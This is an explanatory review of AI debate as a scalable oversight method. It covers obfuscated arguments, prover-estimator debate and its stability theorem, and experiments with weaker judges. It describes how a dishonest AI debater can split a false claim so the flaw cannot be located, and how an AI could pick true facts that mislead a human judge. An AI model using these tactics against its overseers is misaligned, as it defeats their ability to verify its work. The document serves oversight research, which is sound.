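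Claims (1.1) and (1.2) together establish A, and (2.1) and (2.2) together establish A ⇒ F. Checking each case shows that exactly one of the four claims is again false.

| A | B | C | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims is false with probability 1/4.

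Splitting A this way produces two true claims if A is true, and one true claim and one false claim if A is false, so a false argument still has only one false step however many times the debater repeats the split. Splitting A into B and B ⇒ A would be simpler, but if A were true and B false, it would put a false step into the sound half of the argument and give the opponent something extra to find.

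After ten layers of splitting, the argument has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 9.8% chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 922 to have a 90% chance. After twenty layers, the argument has about a million steps, and a judge who checks 100 at random would find the false one about once in 10,000 attempts.

If an argument has 1,024 steps, an opponent who always knew which half to attack could lead the judge to the false step in ten rounds. But against an obfuscated argument, as Shah and colleagues put it, the opponent "can do no better than random guessing", so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly in all ten rounds. The dishonest debater never has to write out all 1,024 steps, because it splits only the claim in dispute. Each round requires one more subclaim from it and doubles the number of places where the flaw could be.

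The formal version proves that a false claim can be split in this way indefinitely, but not that the result would convince anyone, since a judge might well become suspicious of claims like (1.2). In ordinary language, the dishonest debater has the harder task of repeatedly finding subclaims that sound natural and that the opponent can't settle, and the physics trees are the evidence that people can do it.

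### What debaters of limited ability can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial computation, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin can compute anything but may lie, and he sends Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it, and can toss coins to decide what to look at. A yes-or-no question is in MA if two conditions hold:

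- When the answer is "yes", Merlin can send some proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- When the answer is "no", Arthur accepts any proof that Merlin might send with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating his check. MA is therefore much like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and needs to be right only with high probability. Merlin has no opponent, so a judge limited to MA loses most of what the second debater added in the original theory.

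For training, this limits how large an argument can be relative to the computing power available. *Debate update* points out that if developers have enough computing power to check every step, they don't need an elaborate debate. Both AIs can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check them. The arguments could still be far longer than any person could read, but no longer than the AIs could write and the model could check.

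The result is less restrictive for arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required at least 100 wrong steps out of 1,024, a judge who checked 30 steps at random would find a wrong one about 95% of the time, without needing an opponent who knew where to look.

A reader of the post proposed a rule that debaters first write out complete arguments in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's arguments. An honest debater could then search the dishonest argument for a contradiction or an unsupported sentence. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. The rule would stop the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example, who would have to rule out an impossibly large number of factors one by one, while the honest proof is short. But it covers only arguments that the debaters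 have time to write down, so debate under this rule can't solve problems outside MA. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments in the same way and has the same limit.

### Arguments that people can follow and the AI can't search

An AI could know that a conclusion is false and still not find the false step, even when a person could judge every step. This can happen because a step small enough for a layperson may not correspond to anything in the way an expert thinks. When experts have to argue without their own concepts, the argument is longer and structured differently. They may still know from their expertise that the conclusion is wrong, without knowing which of several hundred small steps is false.

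Barnes and Christiano think this is common among people. They argue that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, a step-by-step argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson.

An argument is searchable for an AI when the AI could find a flaw in it if one existed. Suppose the coding agent thinks about logins by following a session from start to end. It could search an argument organized by the events that should end a session, and would notice that a password reset was missing. It might not be able to search an argument arranged file by file, with 900 claims about individual functions. The reviewer could understand any single claim in either argument.

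For debate to work, some argument must be both understandable to the judge and searchable for the AIs. The judge must also have reason to believe that it is searchable, because otherwise the opponent's failure to find a flaw is no evidence that the argument is sound. Debate can therefore fail because every argument that people could follow is too unwieldy for the AI to search, or because the AI knows that an argument is searchable but can't convince the judge. In the login case, a dishonest agent could insist that the file-by-file argument was the natural one and that any flaw in it would be easy to spot. A reviewer who didn't know how AIs think about code would find this hard to dispute.

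Understanding the disputed step is therefore enough only if the judge also knows which flaws the debaters could have found if the argument had contained them.

Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of the suspicious kind, and Barnes called that the obvious next step. She worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend, because they could amount to a feeling, from having solved many physics problems, that one approach gets messier than another. She told Filan that she might distrust an argument about mechanics because it tracked every force, when arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

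Suppose one debater claims that working with energy has given better results on past problems, and the other claims the same for working with forces. In principle, they could settle this by splitting all the problems the first debater had seen into two halves. The first debater would say how well the energy approach had worked on each half, and the opponent would dispute one of the two claims. But an AI that learns efficiently keeps the habits it learned without remembering its results on every example. Neither debater would then know which half to dispute, so a debate about whether an argument can be searched for flaws can itself become impossible to search.

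Barnes concluded that overseers would need another method, such as imitative generalisation, for knowledge of this kind.

### Iterated amplification

The same difficulty affects Christiano's proposed method of iterated amplification, which has no opposing debaters. A developer first trains a model to imitate people doing small tasks. A person then splits a harder question into small ones, gives them to the model and combines the answers. The developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, then repeats the process with the second model. After enough rounds, the latest model should answer as the vast hierarchy of people in the factored cognition hypothesis would.

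Barnes explained in the discussion below *Debate update* that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument here is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model doesn't know how to answer. If someone split the question about RSA-2048 by asking whether each of a vast number of narrow ranges contains a factor, the model could reasonably answer "almost certainly not" every time. Somebody who combined those answers as if each were certain would conclude that the number had no factors, even if everyone had been honest. An overseer couldn't always tell this split from one that led to the right answer, at least not without going through the entire hierarchy of subquestions.

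### How good the evidence is

The evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments is weaker than the reasoning about what would follow if they can. It comes from a small group of researchers and contractors debating a few physics questions. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. She and her colleagues had written a number of these arguments and judged that someone could become good at it with practice, but she didn't think this should convince other people. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was even less clear that the tactic was useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had so many other ways to cause confusion.

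Human experiments could understate the problem because, as Barnes pointed out, AI models might be better than people at a strategy that doesn't come naturally to us. They could also overstate it, because an AI might check thousands of steps in the time a person needs for a handful, so an argument that is obfuscated for a physicist might be easy for an AI to search. But a debate is usually between two copies of the same model, so its opponent could use the same speed to build a larger argument. More capable models would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

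In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and they take this as a sign that debates are likely to end in obfuscation in some settings. The experiments suggest that people who try hard to win with a false answer can discover the tactic. They provide much less evidence about whether training would lead a language model to it, because the debaters were people deliberately looking for weaknesses in the rules.

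No published experiment through 2026 appears to have set out to produce obfuscated arguments with language models. Most experiments with models as debaters have used standard question sets. Researchers could test for obfuscation by taking questions they know the answers to and having a model follow the recipe to defend wrong answers. A second copy of the model would then look for the false step. If it did no better than chance, and judges couldn't tell these arguments from sound ones of the same length, the 2020 finding would hold for that model too.

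Theoretical progress can't replace such a test. In 2025, Barnes praised the theory behind a new debate protocol designed to make obfuscated arguments lose. But she wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts, and that she was keen to see more experiments on making debate work in practice.

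## Prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument wins under the older rules because the opponent has to say where the flaw is and can't. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the defender has to show that those probabilities are wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw, the defender can't show this and gets almost no reward for the argument.

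Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in 2025. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error was in the definition of stability, the condition that a true argument has to meet. The results below are from the corrected version.

### One debate, round by round

Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that her answer is right. In the login case, Alice might answer that the change is safe, and Bob might put the chance of that at 30%. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gives to her answer. They then debate in rounds:

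1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims that she says settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on the earlier ones, for instance 90% if the first subclaim is true and 20% if it is false.
4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. If he was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If he was wrong in the other direction, she loses. If she said he was about right, she neither gains nor loses.
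5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Alice has to name a direction before she sees Bob's new probabilities, so she can't wait for a gap to appear and then claim it. She also chooses which subclaim to pursue, whereas in earlier forms of recursive debate the opponent chose.

A person judges only in the last round, when the current claim is small enough for a person to settle. Until then, the program only checks Bob's probabilities against one another. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts for the person to judge, so Alice can't change them to suit the path the debate took. Alice then gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

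### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one to attack, and he would have a one in eight chance of picking the false one.

Now he can give each subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's probability for it will be too low by 1/8. But she doesn't know that it is true. If she says "too low" and a person settles the subclaim, she gains 1/8 seven times in eight and loses 7/8 the other time:

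7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. If she splits the subclaim into eight more and hides any flaw in the same way, each new one is false with probability 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64. Bob gives each a 63/64 chance of being true, so his estimate for a true one is off by only 1/64.

Bob also has to be consistent with his first answer. He knows that Alice's main claim is false, so he gave it a probability of 0. If he treated the eight subclaims as independent, his probabilities would imply a 34% chance that all eight were true, and Alice could profit from the gap. He avoids this by making each probability depend on the earlier subclaims. The first is true with probability 7/8, the second with probability 6/7 if the first is true, and so on, until the eighth is certainly false if the first seven are true. This lets Bob say that there is a flaw somewhere without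 saying where.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the obfuscated arguments problem to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say exactly where, and the person who wrote it probably can't either.

Few real arguments are as symmetrical as the one with eight subclaims, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed a general way to construct Bob's probabilities. These only have to prevent Alice from making more than a tiny profit, on average, by betting against them, so they can differ from the truth. The construction starts with every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to bet at a profit, it adjusts Bob's probabilities to remove that profit. Each adjustment moves them closer to the truth by at least a certain amount, so the number of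 adjustments is limited. Since the construction uses Alice's own ways of telling true from false, the computing power Bob needs depends on how much Alice needs, however hard the subclaims are.

This works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that in the theory both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

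### Stability

An honest Alice faces the opposite problem. All eight of her subclaims are true, but Bob can pretend that the argument is obfuscated by giving each subclaim a 7/8 chance and the conclusion no chance. Alice knows the subclaims are true, so she can say that 7/8 is too low and win 1/8 for certain. Whether that is enough depends on the argument's stability, which measures how much Bob must doubt the subclaims to reject the conclusion.

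Let ε be the largest error in Bob's probability for any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, however Bob chooses his probabilities,

error in the implied probability of the conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose eight trials all found that a drug works, and all eight findings are correct. The conclusion that the drug works needs at least seven of the findings to be correct, so it fails only if two or more are wrong. If Bob thinks each finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, he expects 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 wrong findings, and the chance of two or more is at most 0.4 / 2 = 20%. This limit is four times his doubt about any single finding, so the stability parameter ρ is 4.

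Bob can reach that limit by dividing the trials into four pairs and saying that each pair has a 5% chance of being the one that is wrong. He then doubts every trial by only 5%, but doubts the conclusion by 20%. Other rules for the same eight trials give other values of ρ:

| Trials that must hold up | Wrong trials needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ | Most that Bob can doubt the conclusion if he doubts each trial by 5% |
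|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 1 | 8 | 40% |
| At least 7 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| At least 5 | 4 | 2 | 10% |
| At least 1 | 8 | 1 | 5% |

The pairs also show how the definition changed. The older definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. Bob's pairs exceed that limit, because once the first trial turns out wrong, he is certain that the second is wrong too. But Alice can challenge only one subclaim at a time, and his overall doubt about each is still just 5%. The corrected definition limits only this overall doubt, so it covers errors that occur together.

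The older definition also required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that false subclaims could overturn, because Bob can always say there is a 5% chance that all the subclaims needed to overturn it are false at once. Errors may therefore grow with every split, by at most a factor of ρ.

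### What Alice can earn

The rewards grow by the same factor. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the largest possible reward rises from 1/256 at the start to 1 when a person gives the verdict. Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of only 20%. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong about some subclaim after each split, by at least these amounts:

| Stage | Largest reward | Bob's smallest possible error |
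|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer | 1/256 | 80 points |
| First split | 1/64 | 20 points |
| Second split | 1/16 | 5 points |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1.25 points |
| Human verdict | 1 | 1.25 points |

By doubting a true answer, Bob avoids losing 80% of 1/256, or about 0.003, to Alice. But she always picks the subclaim he is most wrong about, and in the last round he loses 0.0125 on a claim he has underestimated by 1.25 points. If he had started telling the truth after the first split, he would also have lost 0.0125, because the gap there is 80 points and the reward is 1/64. At each stage, his error can shrink by at most a factor of 4 while the reward grows by a factor of 4, so he always loses more by lying than he gains.

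Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average reward, where d is the number of splits:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim, and her argument is ρ-stable, she can be sure of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.
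- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size can keep her average reward below P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is an error term that shrinks as Bob gets larger.

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/4⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions can average at most 0.9/256 + η. If η were 0.01, that limit would be about 0.0135, more than three times what an honest Alice is guaranteed, so the theorem would give her no reason to be honest.

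So η has to be much smaller than 1/256. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it to ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is now a tolerance that the developers choose. They show that Alice is then wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions in any near-equilibrium of the game, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob gives his best response. If ε is 1%, η is 1/25,600 and the limit on Alice's errors is 5% of questions.

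A value that small makes Bob very large. The bound on the size of the circuit that computes his strategy, which is roughly the number of operations it performs, grows as

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question in bits. Each operation can include running Alice once. The exponential term is there because Bob needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With q = 8, d = 3 and η = 1/25,600, the bound comes to about 8 × 10¹⁷ × n, apart from a constant factor. Three splits into eight produce only 512 claims at the bottom, and it would be far cheaper to check them all.

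The theorem gives an upper limit on how the computation Bob needs grows in large problems. A trained model might manage with far less, much as an experienced reviewer can say which parts of a program look doubtful without testing every path. Each further split multiplies the bound by slightly more than ρ², because of the d² factor, and multiplies the size of the full argument by q. By this measure, debate eventually saves work only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ = 4, each split would need at least 17 subclaims, and Bob would have to be larger still to handle them.

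The theorem doesn't tell developers how to find this Bob either. Computing the adjustments that produce his probabilities requires the true answers, and if developers could compute those, they wouldn't need a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove only that a suitable Bob exists and rely on ordinary training to find one. They advise updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response.

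If training produces a strong Bob, the developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training worked. An average close to 1/256 would mean that she was answering nearly every question correctly. With a weak Bob, this test would be unreliable, because Alice could get the same reward by lying. The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so the outcome of a single debate about a login change could still be wrong.

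### True arguments that fail

Suppose the login change is safe, and Alice defends it with 900 claims that all have to be true for her conclusion to hold, so ρ is 900. Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0 while giving each claim only a 1/900, or 0.11%, chance of being false.

If the developers had set ρ to 4 and Alice made a single split, a stable argument would guarantee her a reward of 1/16. Instead she gets nothing at the start and 1/900 at the end. Bob does better by denying a true claim than by accepting it. Setting ρ to 900 would make her argument count as stable, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 1/810,000 and Bob would need an even smaller η.

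To Bob, the 900 true claims look much like an obfuscated argument with one false claim. The protocol protects the overseer by not rewarding either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol would give no answer where stability failed. It concedes that the protocol would not be very useful if that happened on a large share of questions.

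Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that some arguments deserve to fail because they are unreliable. When a judgement is not clear-cut, an argument is unreliable if a tiny change in the probability of one subclaim would change its conclusion. Scientists who combine many studies in a meta-analysis often check for a similar weakness by removing one study at a time to see whether the result holds. If a drug seemed to work only because of one trial out of eight, most readers would worry, even if they could find nothing wrong with that trial.

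This is convincing for evidence about drugs, but less so for proofs and security. A mathematical proof can depend on a thousand steps all being right and still be far more reliable than a meta-analysis, because each step is close to certain. Software security also depends on every route into the system, since an attacker needs only one open route.

Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes called the older definition pretty strong because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The corrected definition admits short arguments of this kind, with a trade-off, but her objection still holds for long ones. She also doubted that the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*, where the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

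The honest proof in the RSA-2048 example may need every step, but the debaters can search it for flaws. Barnes would like a protocol that could recognise such arguments. Prover-estimator debate, however, tests only whether the argument would still hold given small doubts about its steps.

Some unstable arguments may have stable replacements. For each claim that people judge, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest providing several independent pieces of evidence and going by the majority. Alice could test the login change by resetting a password while logged in through the website, then through the phone app, then from a second browser. She could also have another tool list every place where the system stores sessions. Bob can doubt any one of these pieces of evidence and still accept that together they make it likely that the change is safe. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments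 might also have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. If the same agent wrote all the tests and never thought of the company's old tablet app, the tests might all miss the same flaw, and their agreement would prove little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debate that relies on majority votes needs independence for safety as well as usefulness, because otherwise the vote can give a different answer from the argument it replaced.

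Nobody knows how often experts could find stable arguments for what they know. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for such a question of taste. He saw these questions as similar to asking an AI for research advice.

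Better rules might not remove the need for stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a new protocol in which Bob needs to understand the argument only well enough to pick subclaims on which the outcome depends strongly, and doesn't have to work out whether Alice's subclaims are correct. The paper also proves a matching limit, that debates which split questions this way can efficiently solve only problems with sufficiently stable arguments. It uses the same measure of stability, which it calls fractional block sensitivity. The proof assumes that the protocol can use people's verdicts but no knowledge of how people reach them, so a protocol that used some knowledge of human judgement might still do better.

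### The first experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol on language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks settled the claims at the bottom of each debate.

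Guan and Hou ran training for up to 100 iterations. In each one, they updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score improved slightly at first but kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from the original model barely changed, so training had hardly affected its behaviour. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

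A debate by the trained 3-billion-parameter model shows how basic the failures were. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the whole passage. In runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability.

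Guan and Hou say in their abstract that the agents settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. The results fit the second description better, because the prover hardly changed and so hadn't learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes.

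In Guan and Hou's training, the judge labelled subclaims throughout the debate, and Bob, the estimator, learned from those labels. In the theoretical protocol, a person judges only the last claim, and Bob's other rewards depend on whether his probabilities are consistent. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow to save computing time, and they built no arguments with hidden flaws. So the experiment did not test whether the protocol stops the prover from gaining by obfuscation.

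Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she writes and that Bob plays close to his best, and neither was true in this experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the incentives alone won't produce such debaters from small models in a short training run, but it provides little evidence about models that can already split a question into relevant parts.

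Guan and Hou suggest fixing the parts separately before trying again. Researchers would first check that the judge's labels were consistent, then collect coherent splits from a model without training it, and train an estimator on those splits until its probabilities were reliable. They would then train both debaters together, and try deep arguments with hidden flaws last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend taking Bob's probabilities from the chances the model assigns to words such as "true" and "false", or from repeated answers to the same question. An estimator that struggles to write down a sensible number might still do well measured this way.

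## Whether a less capable judge can use what an AI tells it

A debate can reach the right step and still fail if the judge misreads that step. This can happen even when nobody has trained an AI to mislead the judge. An adviser who only wants the judge to decide well may have to choose between the most relevant fact and a less relevant one that the judge will interpret correctly.

### When the less informative test is the better one

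Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse this choice with a mathematical model. An algorithm decides which tests a doctor should run, and the doctor uses the results to estimate a patient's risk of infection. The true risk is

y = c + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

Each xᵢ is a test result, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the results are independent of one another. The weight aᵢ is how much result i really matters, and c is the average risk. The doctor uses weights of their own, hᵢ, and their own estimate of the average, c̄. If the algorithm leaves out a test, the doctor assumes an average result. When the algorithm shows the set of tests A, the doctor's mean squared error is

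(c − c̄)² + Σ_{i not in A} aᵢ² + Σ_{i in A} (aᵢ − hᵢ)²

Leaving out test i therefore adds aᵢ² to the loss, and showing it adds (aᵢ − hᵢ)². The gain from showing it is the difference, 2aᵢhᵢ − hᵢ². If aᵢ is positive, this gain is positive only when hᵢ lies between 0 and 2aᵢ, so a doctor who gives a result more than twice its proper weight would do better not to see it.

Noti and colleagues illustrate this with invented weights for three tests, in a case where the doctor has the average right.

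| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Cost of leaving it out | Cost of showing it | Gain from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so badly that showing it alone gives an error of 0.30, compared with 0.14 for showing nothing. If the algorithm can show only one test, it should show test 2. Showing tests 2 and 3 is best overall, with an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three.

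So a true and relevant result can make the doctor's judgement worse, which is the kind of harm that usable information doesn't capture.

The best choice also depends on whether the doctor learns. Suppose the doctor discovers a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that, while showing only tests 2 and 3 gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Over three or more patients, showing all three tests gives the lower total loss. Noti and colleagues assume that people learn this way but do not specify what feedback they get. An overseer who never finds out which of the approved code changes were flawed would have little to learn from.

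The algorithm in the model shares the doctor's aim and, in the main analysis, knows exactly how the doctor will misread each test. Noti and colleagues see no formal difference between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them, because in both cases the algorithm adapts to the person's limitations by giving them less information. An AI with a different aim could use the same knowledge to pick the tests that would most mislead the doctor.

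### When there are more relevant facts than turns

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a judge with the opposite problem, one that can understand any fact but hears only a few. In the paper's "feature debate", each of two debaters reveals one fact per round for N rounds, so the judge hears 2N facts. The debaters know everything, and they tell only the truth because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it treats the facts as if nobody had selected them.

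The judge reaches the truth if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal them all, but with even one more fact the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose the login system has ten kinds of session, and a password reset should end all of them. The judge gives each kind a 50% chance of ending. In fact all ten do, so the change is safe. In a debate of five rounds, the honest debater shows that five kinds end, while the opponent spends its turns on true remarks about file names. The judge then puts the chance that the other five also end at 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%. Yet if one kind of session had stayed active after the reset, the opponent could have proved the change unsafe in one turn. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one answer takes far more facts to establish than the other.

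They describe two more ways in which true statements can mislead a competent judge. In an unstable debate, any further fact could reverse the answer, so the judge either stays undecided or swings from one confident verdict to the other. In a debate with distracting evidence, a debater keeps raising problems that sound serious and each take several facts to explain away, until the rounds run out. They suggest one warning sign, which is that if the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth.

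Debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because the judge can combine them in any order. But a short debate still favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. One debater has three facts that each multiply the odds in its favour by 8, and the other has 20 facts that each double the odds in its own favour. All the evidence together favours the second debater by 2,048 to 1. But after three rounds, the judge has heard three facts from each side and favours the first debater by 64 to 1.

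Kovařík and Carey expect real debates to avoid some of these problems because debaters can make general claims. The honest debater could say that sessions of all ten kinds end, and challenge the opponent to name a kind that doesn't. This works only if the judge treats the opponent's failure to name one as evidence.

### Experiments with hidden texts

The early experiments mostly used questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one- or two-turn debates between people, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* groups these tests with experiments in which the judge could see the passage.

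The following year, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who did better in debate than in consultancy when the debaters were human. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the debaters included half of New York University's debate team, and that debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. The 2022 debates differed from these in length as well as in what the judge could see, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which difference mattered.

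In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters. According to Michael's talk, judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, whereas in consultancy they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But Michael thought the AI judge was far too easy to exploit in consultancy, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultants argued for the correct answer half the time. A judge that believed them 90% of the time whichever side they took would be right in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others. That averages 50%, the same as guessing, so debate had an easy baseline to beat. A later experiment, which used a better-calibrated judge and also trained its debaters, still favoured debate.

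All these judges could have understood the information they lacked. The experiments with hidden stories are therefore evidence that debate can bring out relevant facts, but much weaker evidence about whether debate can make a difficult argument comprehensible.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set out to test both. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In some, only the debaters could read the relevant text. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was often a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

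Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Its advantage was less consistent in a harder test, against a judge answering alone. Debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge, though less than letting the judge read the text, and it gave a small advantage or none when the judge could already see everything. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, so models trained as judges might do better.

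They also let the AI choose its own side, as a real adviser would. In consultancy, the judge was then equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right side or the wrong one. With an opponent, the judge did slightly worse when the AI was right and much better when it was wrong. So even judges who gained little accuracy overall became less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Does the judge need a minimum level of ability?

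In 2026, Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research, with Naman Goyal, tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. A proposer solves a coding problem or a logic puzzle. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy has no critic, and in the simplest comparison the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

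*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics and reports macro-F1 scores for eight combinations of task and models. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approved every solution from a model that was right 61% of the time would have an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

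| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
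| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy in five of the eight cases. But for gpt-oss in mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy made the judge do worse.

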